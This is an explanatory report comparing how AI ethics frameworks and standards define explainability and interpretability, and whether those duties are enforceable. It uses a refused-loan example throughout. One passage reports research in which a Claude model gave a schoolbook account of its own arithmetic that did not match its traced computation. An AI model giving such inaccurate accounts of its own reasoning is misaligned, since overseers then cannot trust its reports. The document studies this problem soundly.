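# Explainability and interpretability requirements in AI ethics frameworks, and whether they can be enforced

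## What are explainability and interpretability, and who asks for them?

Explainability and interpretability refer to how well people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrives at its outputs. People use the terms loosely, and organizations distinguish them in different ways. *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, uses "interpretable" to imply some understanding of how the technology works, and "explainable" to imply that a wider range of users can follow why it reached a conclusion. Transparency is the broader idea of making appropriate information about a system available to those who need it, which can include explanations, the source of the data, or the fact that a machine is involved.

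From about 2016, companies, governments, professional societies and standards bodies published many ethical frameworks for AI, and most included some request for explainability or interpretability. Few of the frameworks have legal force, so it is unclear what anyone can do when a developer (the organisation that builds a system) or a deployer (the one that uses it) fails to explain the system.

### Why a learned model can be opaque

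Programmers write the rules of conventional software themselves, but in machine learning they write a training procedure instead. The procedure compares the model's predictions with the known results for a large set of past examples, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the errors shrink. Nobody chooses the parameters individually, and nothing in the procedure makes them correspond to reasons a person would give.

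A small model that adds up points for five facts about a person is easy to understand, because anyone can read the points. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and the effect of one parameter depends on many others, so a developer can print every number and still not know why the network produced a given output. Anthropic builds such networks, and its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its models learn in training arrive "inscrutable to us". Its researchers built tools to trace the internal computation, but even on short prompts the tools captured only a fraction of it, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result.

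A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to understand and one that is proprietary. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its model, but if the model has a billion parameters, readers will understand it about as poorly as its developer does.

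### One refused loan, several kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate, from facts about a loan applicant, the chance that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan if the estimate is above a cut-off. It turns down an applicant who has a low income and a short credit history.

A general explanation (specialists say "global") describes how the model reaches its outputs across all applications, including which facts it uses, how it combines them, and where it tends to go wrong. An individual explanation ("local") gives the reasons for one decision, such as this refusal. Neither can replace the other. If the applicant learns that income usually counts most, she still does not know whether it was the reason for her own refusal, and a regulator that learns why the bank refused her still does not know how the model treats everyone else in her postcode.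 The Royal Society pairs individual explanations with users who want to challenge a result, and general ones with developers who need to know when a system will perform badly. One common form of individual explanation, the counterfactual, states what would have had to be different for the bank to lend, such as an income some thousands higher.

The bank might use an inherently interpretable model, whose decision process people can read directly. An example is a rule that refuses a loan if income is below a certain figure and the credit history is shorter than two years, and otherwise grants it. Anyone who has the rule has the general explanation and can work out the individual one. Or the bank might use a complex model and analyse it after training to produce a post hoc explanation. Analysts change one input at a time and watch the output, rank the inputs by influence, or fit a second, simpler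 model that imitates the first. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a similar division between how a model works and what other information we can get from it. Lipton also distinguishes three levels of understanding how a model works, which cover the entire model, its separate parts, or only the algorithm that trained it.

Some systems are partly interpretable. The Royal Society describes a retinal-scan system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital with two neural networks. The first marks signs of disease on the scan, and the second derives a diagnosis from the marked map. Clinicians can inspect the map, although both networks are of the type people usually call black boxes.

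An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the output. Many explanations are merely plausible. Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant because of her income and gave almost no weight to her credit history. Among the bank's past customers, low earners mostly had short histories too, so an imitation model that uses only credit history could reproduce nearly all the real model's decisions. If the bank relied on the imitation to explain its decisions, it would tell the applicant that her credit history was too short. A loan officer would find that reason sensible, but if she waited two years and applied again on the same income, she would be refused again.

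Rudin sees this mistake in a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so the fitted model could match the scores without computing them the same way. She also argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. That seems too strong for individual explanations, because "Your income was the deciding factor" can be true without reproducing the whole model. But she is right to worry that if a tenth of a bank's explanations are wrong, no applicant can tell whether theirs is one of them.

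Systems that produce fluent text about themselves have the same weakness. Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and then explain its method. It described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. When the researchers traced the model's computation, they found parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Checking an explanation's faithfulness this way requires access to the model's internals, which a bank's customer does not have.

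Rudin advises avoiding the problem in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models from the start. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. The Royal Society accepts that this is true in some settings, but agrees with Rudin that the difference is small on some structured problems. Loan applications seem to be one of these, since their data is a table of meaningful facts. A bank that says its model is too complex to explain may therefore have been able to use an interpretable one instead.

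### What explanations are for

Developers want explanations in order to find faults. The applicant wants to contest the refusal, or to learn what to change. Such needs multiply once a system can hurt somebody. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard for autonomous systems, distinguish five groups with a claim to transparency:

- users, who need to predict what the system will do;
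- the wider public and bystanders, who share space with such systems and debate which of them to allow;
- safety certifiers, who need evidence that the developer tested the system properly;
- accident investigators, who need the events before a failure and ideally the internal decision process as well;
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who draw on all of this to argue over responsibility.

An explanation that serves one group can be useless to another. A chatty sentence from a care robot may reassure its user, but it is no use to an investigator. Winfield and colleagues want investigators to have an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which requires someone to decide to keep records long before anything goes wrong.

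Not everyone wants an explanation if it makes a system less accurate. In 2018 citizens' juries in Britain weighed explanations against accuracy in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors, shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. According to the Royal Society, the jurors put accuracy first in health care, but in criminal justice they valued explanations highly because people might need to challenge a decision. Explanations can also do harm, for example by showing tax evaders which features of a return attract attention. And a true explanation won't help a loan applicant overturn a decision if the bank has no appeal process.

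### Who asks, and with what instruments

Four kinds of body make most of the requests.

| Kind of body | Who makes it up | Example | Typical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Mainly companies and other organisations | Partnership on AI | Principles, guidance |
| Professional body | Individual practitioners | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Codes of conduct, policy statements |
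| Standards body | Experts who draft technical documents by agreement | IEEE Standards Association | Technical standards |
| Government | A state, or several acting together | European Union | Guidelines, law |

The categories overlap: the IEEE is a professional body for engineers as well as the parent of a standards body.

The instruments differ in how binding they are. Only law is enforceable by the state from the outset. A principle is a short statement of what is desirable. A code of conduct sets out duties for a particular group, such as a society's members. A technical standard is an agreed document that offers guidance or, as in the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, sets requirements a product must meet to be labelled compliant. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In certification, an outside auditor states that a product, person or organisation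 meets a standard.

Scholars call most of the rest "soft law". Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines it as a programme that creates substantial expectations that the government cannot directly enforce. Soft law is attractive because any organisation can issue principles quickly and apply them across borders. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, describes soft law as the dominant form of early AI governance.

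The best-known survey of AI ethics guidelines from those years is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), which covers 84 documents, 88% of them dating from after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of the 84, government agencies 18, professional associations and scientific societies 7, and alliances of private companies 4. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, while justice and fairness appeared in 68.

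The 73 is a weak measure of agreement on explainability, because Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it contained any of several ideas, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. A company that promised only to disclose its use of AI would have qualified. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compares 21 guidelines, counts the ideas separately. It found transparency or openness in 15, explainability or interpretability in 10, and certification of AI products in 4. Jobin and colleagues also found that issuers who called for transparency disagreed about what to reveal. Some wanted source code disclosed, and others wanted data use, the system's limitations, or the name of whoever was responsible.

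Later, larger counts produced much the same results. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, examined 200 documents and classed 98% as soft law; 2% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that transparency was one of four principles that had been carried into legislation, but that the guidelines had never converged on how to put any principle into practice. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares ethical guidelines with model cards, the summaries that developers publish alongside their models. Nearly all the guidelines included a requirement to say how and for whom a model generates explanations, but none of the model cards in the study had any information on explainability.

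### Four conditions of enforceability

A duty to explain can be enforced only if a particular person or organisation owes it, it is definite enough to breach, someone can obtain evidence of a breach, and a breach has a consequence. One sentence from *ARCC*, a framework in Corrêa and colleagues' collection, shows how each of these conditions can fail: "Explain the decisions assisted/made by AI systems when appropriate."

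The sentence does not say who must comply. If the bank bought its model from a software firm, the bank can say it never saw inside the model, and the firm can say it never dealt with the applicant. This gap is fairly common. Jobin and colleagues found that 13 of 84 documents specified no audience.

Adding "banks shall" at the front would make clear who owes the duty, but "when appropriate" would still let each bank decide when the duty applies. The word "explain" is almost as vague. A leaflet on how credit scoring works is a kind of general explanation, and a letter saying that the application did not meet the bank's criteria might count as an individual one.

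A stricter draft could require a bank to tell every refused applicant which facts weighed most in the refusal. A bank that gave no reason or a false one would then be in breach, but the applicant has only the letter and cannot tell whether the reason is true. To check, someone would need her data, the model as it stood on the day of the refusal, and permission to run it. The bank or its supplier controls all of these and may claim trade secrecy. If the bank has since replaced the model and kept no copy, it cannot help even if it wants to. Jobin and colleagues noted that calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, whereas the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions.

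Suppose an auditor does get access and finds that the letters are false. If the body that issued the principle has no way to penalise the bank, the bank can ignore the audit. The penalty could be a fine, but it could also be expulsion from an association, a lost certificate or a cancelled contract, provided the bank cared about losing it. Researchers at Arizona State University, whose database Brookings describes, collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, and about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism of enforcement or implementation. That figure includes internal committees and performance indicators, so the share with a penalty for breaking the promise may well be much lower.

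## How do the frameworks define the two terms?

Whether the bank has broken a promise to explain its decision depends first on what it promised. Some frameworks would require the bank to tell the refused applicant the true reason it turned her down. Under others, a general leaflet would be enough, or even a reason that played no part in the decision. To compare them, suppose the model put her chance of failing to repay at 31%, the bank's cut-off was 20%, and her low income accounts for most of the estimate.

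### Two bodies that nearly swap the words

The *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) from the ACM, the professional society for computing, encourages managers of algorithmic systems to produce two kinds of information. Information about the procedures an algorithm uses provides interpretability, and information about its individual decisions provides explainability. For example, the bank would provide interpretability with a leaflet on how its model turns facts about applicants into estimates, and explainability with a letter telling the applicant that her income led to the refusal.

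The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, nearly reverses this. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output", given what the designers built the system to do. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.

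By NIST's definitions, then, the leaflet provides explainability. The letter provides interpretability, because NIST suggests addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. If the bank sends letters but never describes its model, it provides what the ACM calls explainability and NIST calls interpretability.

The reversal is not exact. NIST's "how" question is about a decision, so both bodies would count a step-by-step record of the calculation for this one applicant as explainability. NIST's interpretability also includes what an output means to the person reading it, which the ACM has no word for. A loan officer who sees "31%" needs to know that the bank expects about 31 of every 100 such applicants to default. She can know that without knowing which facts produced the number.

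NIST doesn't seem to use its own definition consistently. Earlier in the same chapter, it warns that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. But telling an applicant what her 31% means, and why the model produced it, doesn't change the model's accuracy. The warning makes more sense if interpretability means using a model simple enough for people to read, which is how Rudin and many other researchers use the word.

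The two bodies also treat accuracy differently. Baeza-Yates and Matthews insist on distinguishing explanations from "after-the-fact rationalizations", which do not reflect the evidence or the process behind a conclusion. They add that an incorrect explanation may be worse than none, and give the example of health systems, where one symptom can correspond to many illnesses. NIST's definitions do not mention accuracy. The agency bases them on the assumption that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. That is an odd basis, since a reassuring but false explanation could also change what people perceive.

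### "Why", "how" and important factors

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, gives explainability two meanings on the same page. ITI (2022) first defines it as a system's property of expressing "important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans can understand them, and adds that it should answer "why" the system made its decision. Further down, ITI suggests thinking of explainability as "focused more on the how", and of interpretability as focused more on the cause of the decision.

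The applicant would get a different letter under each sentence. One would give the reason for the decision: "Your income was too low." The other would describe how the model works, which gives her nothing to act on: "The model converts eleven facts about you into numbers, weights them and adds them up." A company that had adopted ITI's paper could send either letter and quote the paper in its defence.

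ITI took the first definition from ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary standard published jointly in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The second resembles the division between how and why that NIST published four months after ITI's paper. ITI says it prefers the ISO/IEC wording for consistency and offers the other only as a helpful distinction, so ITI should probably be held to the first, "why" definition.

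Under that definition, the bank must name a factor that was important and that influenced the result. A trivial input would not qualify, and neither would a merely plausible reason. The bank need not show that refusing was the best decision, because ITI says that an explanation answers "why" without arguing that the decision was optimal. The bank can therefore report truthfully that the model refused her because of her income, even if a better model would have lent to her.

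### Reasons that need not be the real ones

In September 2025 the same two standards bodies published a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 6254. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose explainability as an umbrella term. They note that some people call the same concept interpretability, and decline to distinguish between the two. The specification's title nevertheless contains both words, though it had only "explainability" when ITI listed the project in 2022.

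Explainability, for ISO/IEC, is the property of a system that lets "a given human audience" grasp the reasons for its behaviour. The behaviour can be one decision or a pattern across many, so the term takes in both general and individual explanations. The reasons can be either rationales or justifications:

- A rationale is information "based on which decisions are made". For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process.
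- A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision" from the possible outcomes. It carries no assumption about which causes actually affected the process.

ISO/IEC define an explanation as the result of expressing a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand. They included this definition in their March 2025 draft and kept it in the published text.

Suppose a second bank's system checks income, then credit history, and refuses applicants at the first check they fail. The applicant fails on income, so the system never reaches her credit history, which is also too short. "Your income is too low" is a rationale. "Your credit history is too short" is a justification, because a short history is enough for this bank to refuse someone, although it played no part in her refusal. TS 6254 counts both sentences as explanations, so an explanation in its sense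 need not be faithful to how the system reached its decision.

It is less clear how far a justification may depart from the actual system. ISO/IEC define a cause as a circumstance that "can lead to" a given decision. A short credit history can lead to a refusal at the second bank, but hardly at the first, whose model gives credit history almost no weight. Read strictly, the definition would therefore bar the first bank from citing credit history. But the definition has no test of sufficiency, so the bank could at least argue that a short history is sufficient if a sensible loan officer would refuse a loan because of it.

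One good reason to want justifications is that, as ISO/IEC observe, people who use AI systems often need to justify their own actions to others. A loan officer deciding whether to uphold a refusal needs to know whether there are good grounds for it, regardless of how the model produced it. The specification also uses a loan applicant as an example of an end user, and recommends emphasising what that person can understand and control. If the model counted both her age and her debts against her, telling her about the debts would be more useful.

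But TS 6254 allows an explanation to cite something that had no influence on the decision, as well as to choose the most useful of several real influences. It states that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Yet the goals it lists for explainability include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and ensuring that a decision was "taken for the right reasons". A justification can't do either, because it may leave out the reasons the system acted on.

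The specification has a measure called behavioural accuracy, which compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions. It would catch an explanation that predicted approval for someone the bank refused, but the imitation model from the previous section would score highly while naming the wrong cause.

### Honest, and accessible to non-experts

By contrast, the draft IEEE standard for autonomous systems that Winfield and colleagues describe requires information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive. It defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the system. The information must also be relevant to the causes of "some action, decision or behavior" and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The second bank's letter about credit history would fail because, although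 her history is short, it is deceptive to give this as the reason.

Explainability is the part of transparency that ordinary people can use. Winfield and colleagues define it as the extent to which a system's "internal state and decision-making processes" are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". If a bank gave a regulator's engineers a full technical manual for its system, the system would be transparent to them, but it would be no more explainable unless a lay person could also follow the manual.

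The IEEE definition leaves out much of what researchers mean by explainable AI. Many of their methods are tools for specialists to inspect a model, and ITI notes that companies often deploy explainability for engineers fixing bugs rather than for users. A bank could have excellent tools of this kind and still score poorly on explainability in the IEEE sense. The same tools would count under TS 6254, because engineers can be the "given human audience".

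### Frameworks that ask without defining

In the seventh of its *Tenets*, Partnership on AI says it believes the operation of AI systems should be "understandable and interpretable by people, for purposes of explaining the technology". It doesn't define either adjective. The last phrase suggests general explanations, since it refers to the technology and not to decisions about individuals. A bank could probably satisfy the tenet with a leaflet on how it uses machine learning in credit scoring, even if the leaflet didn't tell an applicant why she was refused.

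Governments acting together have produced looser definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, treats transparency and explainability as one principle. OECD (2024) asks those who build or operate AI to provide, "where feasible and useful", plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic "that led to" an output. The phrase "that led to" implies real causes, but the list is joined by "and/or", so the bank could describe its data sources and leave out the factor that led it to reject the application. According to Winfield and colleagues' summary of its guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI made explainability one of three elements of transparency, alongside traceability and communication.

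### What counts as transparency

The frameworks agree that transparency is the broader idea but differ on whether it includes explainability. ITI, the IEEE drafters and the European expert group treat explainability as part of transparency. NIST calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other". ISO/IEC exclude transparency from their concept of explainability.

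Suppose the bank tells the applicant only that a machine assessed her. ITI calls this disclosure and counts it as a form of transparency, which at the highest level means being clear about how a system "is built, operated, and functions". The notice alone would not meet the IEEE definition, because it doesn't give the causes of the refusal. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, including those who don't know that they are dealing with an AI system, as many loan applicants may not.

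Baeza-Yates and Matthews treat transparency mainly as record-keeping by developers. They encourage developers to document how they chose their data, variables and models, and how they checked for bias. They also want a system to indicate its confidence in each output, so that a person can step in when confidence is low. For the refused loan, the bank would keep a file on why it trained its model on past customers, and the system would give some indication of how uncertain the 31% is. The file might help an auditor find that few of those customers were low earners, but it would not explain why the applicant was refused.

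The two ISO/IEC definitions of transparency differ by one verb. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to the relevant stakeholders. The newer TS 6254 changes this to "communicated". A bank that posts a description of its model on an obscure page of its website has made the information available, but it could hardly claim to have communicated it to an applicant who never finds the page. Neither definition specifies what information is "appropriate", and according to a note in the newer one, disclosing too much can breach security, privacy or confidentiality.

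### The definitions side by side

The table compares definitions of explainability, and includes interpretability where a body defines it separately. The last column shows whether the term refers to a property of the system, which it can have even if its owner explains nothing, or to something the owner must do.

| Framework | Object | Audience | Must it be true? | Property or act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
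| ACM statement, by Baeza-Yates and Matthews | Interpretability: the algorithm's procedures. Explainability: specific decisions | Not specified | Yes; rationalisations are not explanations | Act: managers produce information |
| NIST | Explainability: the system's mechanisms. Interpretability: the meaning of its outputs | Operators, overseers and users | Not stated | Mixed: a characteristic of the system, but defined as a representation that somebody must make |
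| ITI, following ISO/IEC 22989 | The system's results | Humans in general | Implied: factors must have influenced the result | Property |
| IEEE draft, described by Winfield and colleagues | The system's internal state and decision process | Non-experts | Yes, since explainability is part of transparency, which must be honest | Property, within transparency, which is an act |
| TS 6254, by ISO/IEC | The system's behaviour, including single decisions | Any given human audience | No; a justification is enough | Property |
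| Partnership on AI | The operation of systems | People in general | Not stated | Property |
| OECD | A prediction, recommendation or decision | People affected | Implied: factors that "led to" the output | Act: provide information |

The last column matters to the applicant. Suppose the bank uses a short, readable rule and shows it only to its own staff. Under TS 6254, it can truthfully call the system explainable even though the applicant receives nothing, because the staff are a human audience and the rule lets them understand the reasons. ISO/IEC describe such a model as having intrinsic interpretability, meaning that it holds its criteria "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". Under the ACM's wording, a bank that produces no information about its procedures or decisions has provided neither interpretability nor explainability, however simple its model.

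Three disclosures show how far the verdicts can diverge.

Suppose the bank gives its regulator a technical manual that completely describes a neural network's layers and training. The manual counts as explainability for NIST because it represents the system's mechanisms, and as interpretability for the ACM because it describes procedures. It fails the IEEE definition of explainability and the OECD's request for plain information because non-experts can't follow it. It may fail TS 6254 even with an expert audience, since an engineer can know every layer of a network without knowing the reasons for a refusal. ISO/IEC observe that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

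The bank sends the applicant a letter truthfully stating that low income was the main reason for its decision. This is explainability as the ACM, ITI and ISO/IEC define it, and it is the kind of information the OECD asks for. Under NIST's definitions it is interpretability but not explainability, because the letter gives too little detail about the model's mechanisms. The IEEE draft treats explainability as a matter of degree, and by its definition the letter would give her limited access to the decision process.

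The second bank writes to tell her that her credit history was too short, although its system stopped at the income check. TS 6254 accepts this as a justification, while the ACM would class it as an after-the-fact rationalisation. It fails under ISO/IEC 22989 because her credit history did not influence the result, and the IEEE would reject it as deceptive. NIST's definitions don't settle the matter because they refer to "why" without stating that the answer must be correct.

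### Does the variation matter?

These differences in definition are arguably harmless. Winfield and colleagues suspect that no ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, and offer theirs as a workable one for a self-contained standard. On this view, a document only needs to define its terms and use them consistently. Lawyers already work with statutes that define "vehicle" differently. ISO/IEC take a similar approach, describing methods that organisations can use to comply with regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another".

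The ACM and NIST swap the meanings of the two terms, but this makes little practical difference. A bank that publishes a sound account of its model and gives each refused applicant a true and specific reason has done what both ask, whichever term is used for each. An auditor who knows about the swap can easily translate between them.

Sellers often call a model explainable without defining the word. A software firm that sells the bank a model may advertise it as "explainable", and the bank cannot tell whether the firm means a manual for engineers, a tool that names the real cause of each refusal, or one that produces acceptable-sounding grounds. If a rival firm uses the word in another sense, the bank cannot meaningfully compare the two products on explainability until it asks each firm what it meant. Surveys of ethical frameworks have a similar problem. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* counts how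 many guidelines used the idea in some form, but not how many the letter about credit history would fail to satisfy.

The industry group ITI has made this argument about law, telling policymakers that companies will find it difficult to comply without a clear definition of transparency. Its example is the draft of the European Union's AI Act debated in 2022. One article used transparency in a sense close to interpretability, and another used it to mean telling people that they were dealing with a machine. The complaint was fair, and it applies equally to a paper that defines explainability by "why" and then by "how".

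An auditor could use a glossary to match NIST's "interpretability" roughly to the ACM's "explainability", but a glossary would not settle whether an explanation must give the system's actual reasons or can merely justify its output. The risk of confusing the two is greatest with TS 6254, because ISO/IEC present it as practical help with regulatory compliance. A developer could choose a method from it that generates justifications, use it to answer a rule that demands the actual reasons, and believe in good faith that it had complied. The frameworks also differ in substance on who the explanation is for and whether explainability is a property of the system or an act of explaining. These differences determine whether the applicant is owed anything at all.

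So two claims of explainability can be compared only if each specifies what the owner explains, to whom, whether the reasons given are the actual reasons, and whether the owner gives them or merely could. Of the definitions here, the IEEE draft's definitions of transparency and explainability come closest to specifying all four, but only when read together.

### NIST's revision

NIST may change its definitions, because a notice on its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that a revised version is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That list does not include explainability or interpretability, and the passage that defines them mentions none of the three subjects.

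No draft of the revision appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions still stand. NIST has meanwhile worked on additions to the framework. The agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces an April 2026 concept note for a companion guide on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The United States now has two official-looking vocabularies for these terms. INCITS (2026), the American committee for information technology standards, adopted TS 6254 unchanged as a national document. An American bank can therefore cite a NIST framework that separates explainability from interpretability, or a national specification that does not. NIST has said it will keep aligning its framework with applicable international standards. If it aligned these definitions with TS 6254, they would no longer be nearly the reverse of the ACM's, but they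 would include a notion of explanation that the ACM rejects.

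## What do industry consortia ask of developers?

A definition determines what would count as explaining the refused loan, but whether the bank has to explain it depends on whom a framework addresses and how strongly it is worded. Partnership on AI mostly addresses companies and uses mild language. The trade association ITI addressed its most detailed requests to governments.

### A tenet that names no act

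Partnership on AI adopted its eight tenets in 2016. It introduces them by saying that its members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them, which makes clear that the commitment is the members' own. Its review of 2025 lists more than a hundred partners, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the BBC, UNICEF and two large American lenders, Capital One and JPMorganChase.

The members' promise is much less clear. In the seventh tenet they say they "believe that it is important" for people to be able to understand and interpret the operation of AI systems. The sixth tenet is firmer. It begins "We will work to" and lists acts, such as opposing AI that would violate human rights, so a member that helped to build such a system would have broken it. But a bank that never explained its refusals could still believe that explanation is important, and could point to research it had paid for as evidence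 that it had endeavoured to uphold that belief. The seventh tenet therefore meets the first condition of enforceability, because it is clear who has the duty, but fails the second, because the duty is too vague to breach.

Companies had a respectable reason for caution, since they could hardly promise explanations that researchers did not yet know how to produce. The Partnership's executive director told Congress that the field still had to develop systems able to give reasons for their inferences (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). But this excuses only the makers of complex models, because a bank using a short list of rules could have promised in 2016 to explain its decisions.

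### Documentation instead of explanation

The Partnership's first practical project on transparency was ABOUT ML, a guide to documenting machine-learning systems. AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) dates the launch to May 2019. The project's opening section includes efforts to increase explainability and interpretability as part of transparency, but the guide itself is about documentation.

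Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* argues that because a learned model is hard to make transparent, it becomes more important to be transparent about what surrounds it, such as the data and the development process. The document mentions explainability as a separate field and refers readers to other literature.

A bank that followed ABOUT ML would keep a file much like the one the ACM's statement encourages. The applicant could not learn from it why the bank refused her. The bank would have to start the file early, because some information "may be irretrievably lost" if nobody records it during development.

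The guide also doesn't oblige the bank to keep one. Partnership on AI wrote it primarily for "individual champions", employees who might persuade their organisations to adopt documentation. If these employees fail, they have broken no duty, and their organisations never accepted one. In the project overview, Partnership on AI describes the guide as an "adaptive resource", not "a rigid list of requirements". Partnership on AI acknowledges that such looseness causes problems. It observes that organisations interpret transparency so inconsistently that practical measures are difficult to design, and that the lack of practical theory hinders outside auditors.

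### Foundation models

The Partnership on AI's next large framework, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), addresses "model providers", the organisations that train foundation models. These models are trained on vast amounts of data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The framework has 22 guidelines, on matters from security testing to the pay and treatment of data workers, and all of them apply to the most capable models when providers offer them through restricted access. None is about explaining outputs. The closest are requests that providers publish a model's "key ingredients", document it for developers who build on it, and support third-party inspection.

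A year later, the Partnership on AI expanded the guidance into checklists. In *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), the checklist for the most capable models under restricted access divides each guideline into baseline and recommended practices. Its only mention of interpretability is in a baseline practice. Providers should set up internal evaluations before release, "including testing for fairness, interpretability, output harms" and novel risks.

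This is the closest the Partnership comes to imposing a duty, because it specifies who should act and what they should do. A provider that ran no interpretability test would clearly fall short. But the checklist sets no test method or pass mark, so a provider could test its model, find it completely opaque, and still release it. The checklist tells providers to address the risks they identify and document their results, but it lets them decide whether opacity is a risk. It suggests bodies that can help with risk assessment and evaluation, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, but none that can help with explanation.

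For openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, Partnership on AI assigns each measure to a primary actor and often a secondary one. This is better on the first condition, because a bank's credit tool might involve a model provider, a company that adapts the model and an application developer. The wording is weaker, though. Providers "can" supply downstream developers with documentation such as model cards, and hosting services "could" check that documentation for completeness, so neither would be in breach if they didn't.

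### The Partnership's recent work

Explanation has not become more prominent since. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measures how well 13 providers share four kinds of information: how people use their models, research on effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and feedback from users. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the Partnership divided these four sharing practices into 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). A provider could do well on all four even if nobody can explain its model's outputs.

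In July 2026 the Partnership on AI published a draft of its *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, which covers what companies should tell investors and the public about their use of AI. The draft suggests reporting, for instance, whether the board signs off on audits of AI systems and how people harmed by a system can obtain a remedy. It has no item on explanations, and the Partnership states that the draft defines no new requirements.

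The draft relies on existing reporting standards, which require a company to disclose only material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably influence the report's main readers. An investor might well want to know that a bank cannot explain why it refuses applicants, since the bank could face lawsuits. That general inability might therefore belong in the bank's annual report, but the reasons for refusing a particular applicant never would.

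AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, published in October 2026, Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently generate the records needed to monitor them. If an agent gathers an applicant's documents, queries a credit agency and recommends a refusal, a bank without a record of those steps may be unable to reconstruct what happened, even if it is willing to explain the decision.

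### A trade association's advice to lawmakers

ITI's 2022 principles give far more detail about who should explain what, but they are advice to policymakers. They set no expectations for ITI's own members beyond what a future law might require.

ITI argues that "not all AI systems need to be explainable", because many uses carry little or no risk and a duty to explain them would burden companies without helping anyone. It also holds that explanations don't guarantee trustworthiness, since they can give people misplaced confidence in a system. It therefore wants requirements for post hoc explanations to focus on high-risk uses, where a bad outcome could significantly affect people's health, safety, freedom or rights, or discriminate against them. Such requirements would exempt a spam filter but probably cover lending, because of the danger of discrimination.

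ITI would place most of the duty on deployers. It argues that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know where a customer will use it, on what data, or whom the outputs will affect. It says "only the actual deployer" should be responsible for telling people that they are dealing with a machine, although the developer's terms of sale should not forbid this disclosure. The argument is convincing for disclosure, because only the deployer, such as a bank, knows when it is talking to an applicant. It is weaker for explanations. A truthful letter explaining the bank's decision may need to cover both the applicant's circumstances, which the bank knows, and how the model works, which the supplier knows if the bank bought the model. A law that bound only the bank would have to give it a way to get that information from its supplier.

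ITI also wants requirements to apply only after deployment, because earlier ones would be "difficult, if not impossible, to efficiently implement". But the bank makes its most important decision about explainability before deployment, when it chooses between a readable rule and a complex model. A law that followed ITI's proposal could require the bank to analyse a complex model after deployment, but not to consider a readable rule first.

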